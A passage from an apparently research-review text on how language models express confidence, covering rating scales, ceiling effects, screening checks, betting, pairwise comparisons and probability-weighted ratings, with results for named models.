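In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. When the models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 on 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were right.

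The preference for round numbers persists even when the scale's upper limit isn't round. On a scale from 0 to 73, only 20% of the possible ratings are multiples of five, but they made up 77% of GPT-5.2's ratings. Dai and Wang suggest that models favor these numbers because such numbers are common in training text.

They also compared five scales. The table shows averages over the six models and an older one, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

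| Scale | Possible ratings | Meta-d′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 6 | 1.34 | 0.70 |
| 0 to 10 | 11 | 1.45 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 20 | 21 | 1.59 | 0.82 |
| 0 to 50 | 51 | 1.49 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 100 | 101 | 1.51 | 0.76 |

Every model did best on the scale from 0 to 20, though GPT-5.2's M-ratio was only 0.03 higher there than on the scale from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang write that five to seven categories usually work best for people, and they suggest that effort and fatigue limit people but not models. But the research on people measured the scales' reliability and validity, not M-ratio, so the two results are not directly comparable.

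The advantage of the 0-to-20 scale is also less certain than the table suggests, because Dai and Wang did not compute M-ratio in the usual way. They split the ratings into high and low at 90% or 95% of the scale's maximum, then put the type 2 hit and false alarm rates into the formula for d′, the flawed shortcut described earlier. They also calculated the d′ in the denominator from the same ratings, as in Cacioli's abandoned M-ratios for open-ended questions. The split also falls in a different place on each scale. With the 90% cutoff, high ratings are 91 to 100 on the longest scale, 19 and 20 on the 0-to-20 scale, and only 10 on the 0-to-10 scale.

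The same problem affects their test of the scale's endpoints. They kept the top at 100 and raised the bottom to 20, 40 or 60, telling the models that the lowest number meant no confidence. Raising it to 20 made no significant difference, but raising it to 60 cut GPT-5.2's M-ratio from 0.92 to 0.69 and Qwen3-30B's from 0.62 to 0.43. The models clearly failed to adjust, since 90% of Qwen3-30B's ratings fell within a range of little more than one point. But some of the drop in M-ratio may come from splitting ratings into high and low at 90% of the scale. A rating of 95 is above that mark on a scale from 0 to 100 but only 87.5% of the way up a scale from 60 to 100, so an unchanged rating goes from high to low.

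Type 2 AUROC needs no such split, so comparing it across scales would be a better test. Even if the 0-to-20 scale helps models flag their mistakes, it may measure responses to strong evidence poorly, because it has no step between 95% and 100%.

### When the first estimate is already 100%

A model that starts at 100% cannot become more confident when it receives better evidence. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, ran into this problem when measuring how much one new sentence changes a model's estimate. A caption might describe a boy with a fishing rod, and the model would estimate the probability that he is near water. In a separate query, the model gave a new estimate after reading an extra sentence that people had written to make that more or less likely.

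To get fewer extreme answers, Jhang also asked for five estimates, each with a weight, and took their weighted average. In the table, an extreme answer is at most 5% or at least 95%. Movement is how many percentage points the estimate moved in the expected direction, on average.

| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
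|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | 22.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | 22.5 |

Asking for five estimates reduced extreme answers in all 15 set-ups that Jhang tested, but it usually also made the answers move less. Averaging explains part of this, because it pulls scattered estimates towards the middle. It does not explain OLMo's result, since even the estimate that OLMo weighted most heavily moved by only about 5.5 points.

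If the ceiling had kept a response to the evidence from showing, removing it should have made more estimates move in the right direction. That didn't happen with Qwen3-8B. After sentences that should have raised its estimate, the share of estimates that didn't change fell from 23% to 5%, but the share that moved the wrong way rose from 14% to 34%. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share that moved the right way rose slightly, from 83% to 87%. Asking for five estimates may therefore reveal some hidden sensitivity in a strong model, but in a weak one it mostly turns unchanged estimates into noisy ones.

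How a model is asked for its estimates can affect them more than the strength of the evidence does. Jhang also changed "Here is something else you learned" to "Someone said that", which makes the new sentence less trustworthy. This change reduced how far the estimates moved by 2.0 points in Qwen3-8B and 4.8 in OLMo, while asking for five estimates instead of one reduced it by 7.9 and 13.7. In GPT-6.1 Sol, the change in wording had the larger effect, 5.4 points compared with 2.5. None of these figures shows whether the models moved by the right amount, because the sentences are labeled only with the direction in which the estimates should move.

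Researchers can avoid the ceiling more reliably by choosing weaker evidence. In the coin and shared-source problems, they can set the evidence so that the correct confidence runs from 55% to 90%. To study stronger evidence, they could ask the model how many answers like this one would include a single mistake. A model that would have reported 100% confidence in two cases could then answer 50 in one and 150 in the other.

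### Screening the ratings first

Clinical personality questionnaires include checks for people who answer "true" to everything or deny every problem. Cacioli's *Before You Interpret the Profile* (April 2026) proposed similar checks for language models. Twenty models answered questions, then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet that it was right. The checks flag a model that keeps nearly all its wrong answers, withdraws most of its right ones, or withdraws right answers more often than wrong ones. Four models failed and two more got a warning.

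DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer 71 of the questions, and Cacioli's software recorded each refusal as a wrong answer that the model kept and bet on. This error contributed to the most striking failure, in which the model appeared to withdraw its right answers and keep its wrong ones. Cacioli's corrected version, *Screen Before You Interpret* (November 2026), retracts that result and adds a requirement that confidence measurably track correctness. Now one model fails, four are undecided and 15 pass. DeepSeek-R1 still fails, because it withdrew 95% of its right answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, but 24 is too few for a firm verdict. A model must give at least 35 wrong answers before it can fail on that ground, even if it keeps all of them.

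Cacioli found a similar error in the data for the *Metacognitive Profile Atlas*. The software entered 50 whenever it could not find a rating in GPT-oss-120B's reply, which happened for 980 of 1,500 questions. In an experiment with graded evidence, such entries could make a model look unresponsive to the evidence. Researchers should therefore exclude replies with missing ratings before drawing any curve.

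When models rate their confidence from 0 to 100, whether they pass depends on the cutoff between high and low confidence. Of the *Atlas*'s 33 models, 24 fail with a cutoff of 50 because they almost never give a rating that low, but 28 or 29 pass with a cutoff between 90 and 95. The ratings of a model that fails at 50 may still be informative, but a user cannot sort its answers with that cutoff. A model that passes with one kind of question also may not pass with another. Gemma 3 12B passed when it chose between keeping and withdrawing answers, but its ratings from 0 to 100 had an AUROC of 0.505, about chance.

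The checks do not use evidence strength, so data that fail them may still be useful for studying it. Cacioli's *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested seven small models on trivia questions. On average, 92% of a model's ratings were 95 or higher, and all seven models failed an early version of the checks with the cutoff at 50. The average rating for each question still followed its difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.50.

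Replacing the numbers with a ten-step worded scale like Kumaran's gave worse results in that study, and five of the seven models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly. A likely cause is that the prompt included an instruction to rate "the answer above" but no instruction to answer the question first. Kumaran avoids this problem by asking for confidence in a separate query after the model has answered.

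### Bets and comparisons

A single bet is a coarser measure than a rating, since the model can only accept or refuse. Varying the odds makes it finer. If a bet wins w points when the answer is right and loses l when it is wrong, accepting pays on average when

probability of being right > l / (w + l)

Researchers could use bets to measure a model's confidence in the range of evidence strengths where its ratings are all 100. A bet that wins 1 point if the model is right and loses 9 if it is wrong is worth taking when the probability of being right is above 90%. If the loss is 99 points, the bet is worth taking above 99%. Researchers could then find the evidence strength at which the model starts to accept each bet.

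However, bets measure a decision, which also depends on how cautious the model is. Decisions about the same answer can diverge widely. Cacioli reports that DeepSeek-R1 both withdrew its answer and bet that it was correct in 37% of the cases where it was right. If stated confidence already reflects readiness to commit, as Kumaran argues, bets would not remove that influence and could strengthen it.

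Forced comparisons avoid numbers altogether. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (2025) has a model say which of two questions it is more confident of answering correctly, then turns many such choices into scores. One method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that

P(model prefers question i to question j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ))

where s is a question's score. Only differences between scores matter, so a model that became more confident about every question by the same amount would get the same scores. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) uses a related method and then stretches the scores to run from 0 to 100. A set of questions on which the model is 97% to 99% sure could therefore produce the same scores as a set on which it is 10% to 90% sure. The scores measure relative confidence and should not be compared with accuracy.

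Direct comparisons are a good way to check whether a model's confidence differs between answers that it rates at the top of the scale. Suppose a model rates two answers at 100, but one is based on stronger evidence. If the model is asked which answer it is more confident in, and it picks the better-supported one 90% of the time regardless of the order in which they are presented, then it can detect a difference that the ratings didn't show. This test may slightly overstate what the model detects when it rates each answer separately, because seeing both together may make the difference easier to notice.

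### The probabilities behind a rating

When a model prints "95", it may have been almost as likely to print "90". Researchers can use these probabilities to recover some of what rounding removes. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, replace the printed rating with an average over the possible digits d:

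rating = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

If the first digit of a confidence rating has an 80% probability of being 9 and a 20% probability of being 8, and the second digit is certain to be 5, the probability-weighted average is 93 instead of the most likely rating, 95.

Qwen3-32B printed only eight different ratings when it classified the sentiment of sentences, and more than half of all its ratings were 95. The weighted average produced 630 different values from the same replies, which gave users a finer choice of cut-off. To make the remaining answers at least 98% accurate, they had to discard 28% of all answers instead of 40%. But across four datasets, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so most of the new distinctions did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

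The method is more promising for measuring responses to evidence than that small gain suggests. As evidence improves, the probability of "95" can rise steadily while the model still prints "90". The formula cannot produce a rating of 100, but *ConfTuner* (2025) describes a version that calculates a probability for every rating from 0 to 100. Once the printed rating reaches its maximum, researchers could also track the difference between the logits for "100" and "95", which can keep growing. That difference would show whether the model still responds to stronger evidence, but it would not be a probability of being right.

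The probability of the answer cannot replace the probabilities of the ratings. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B's answer probabilities explained little of its stated confidence, whereas a second rating of the same answer explained 40% of the variance in the first. The probabilities of the ratings are closer to the model's stated confidence, but some companies do not release them, and users see only the printed number. If that number stays at 95 while the probabilities behind it shift, the scale keeps users from seeing the model's response.
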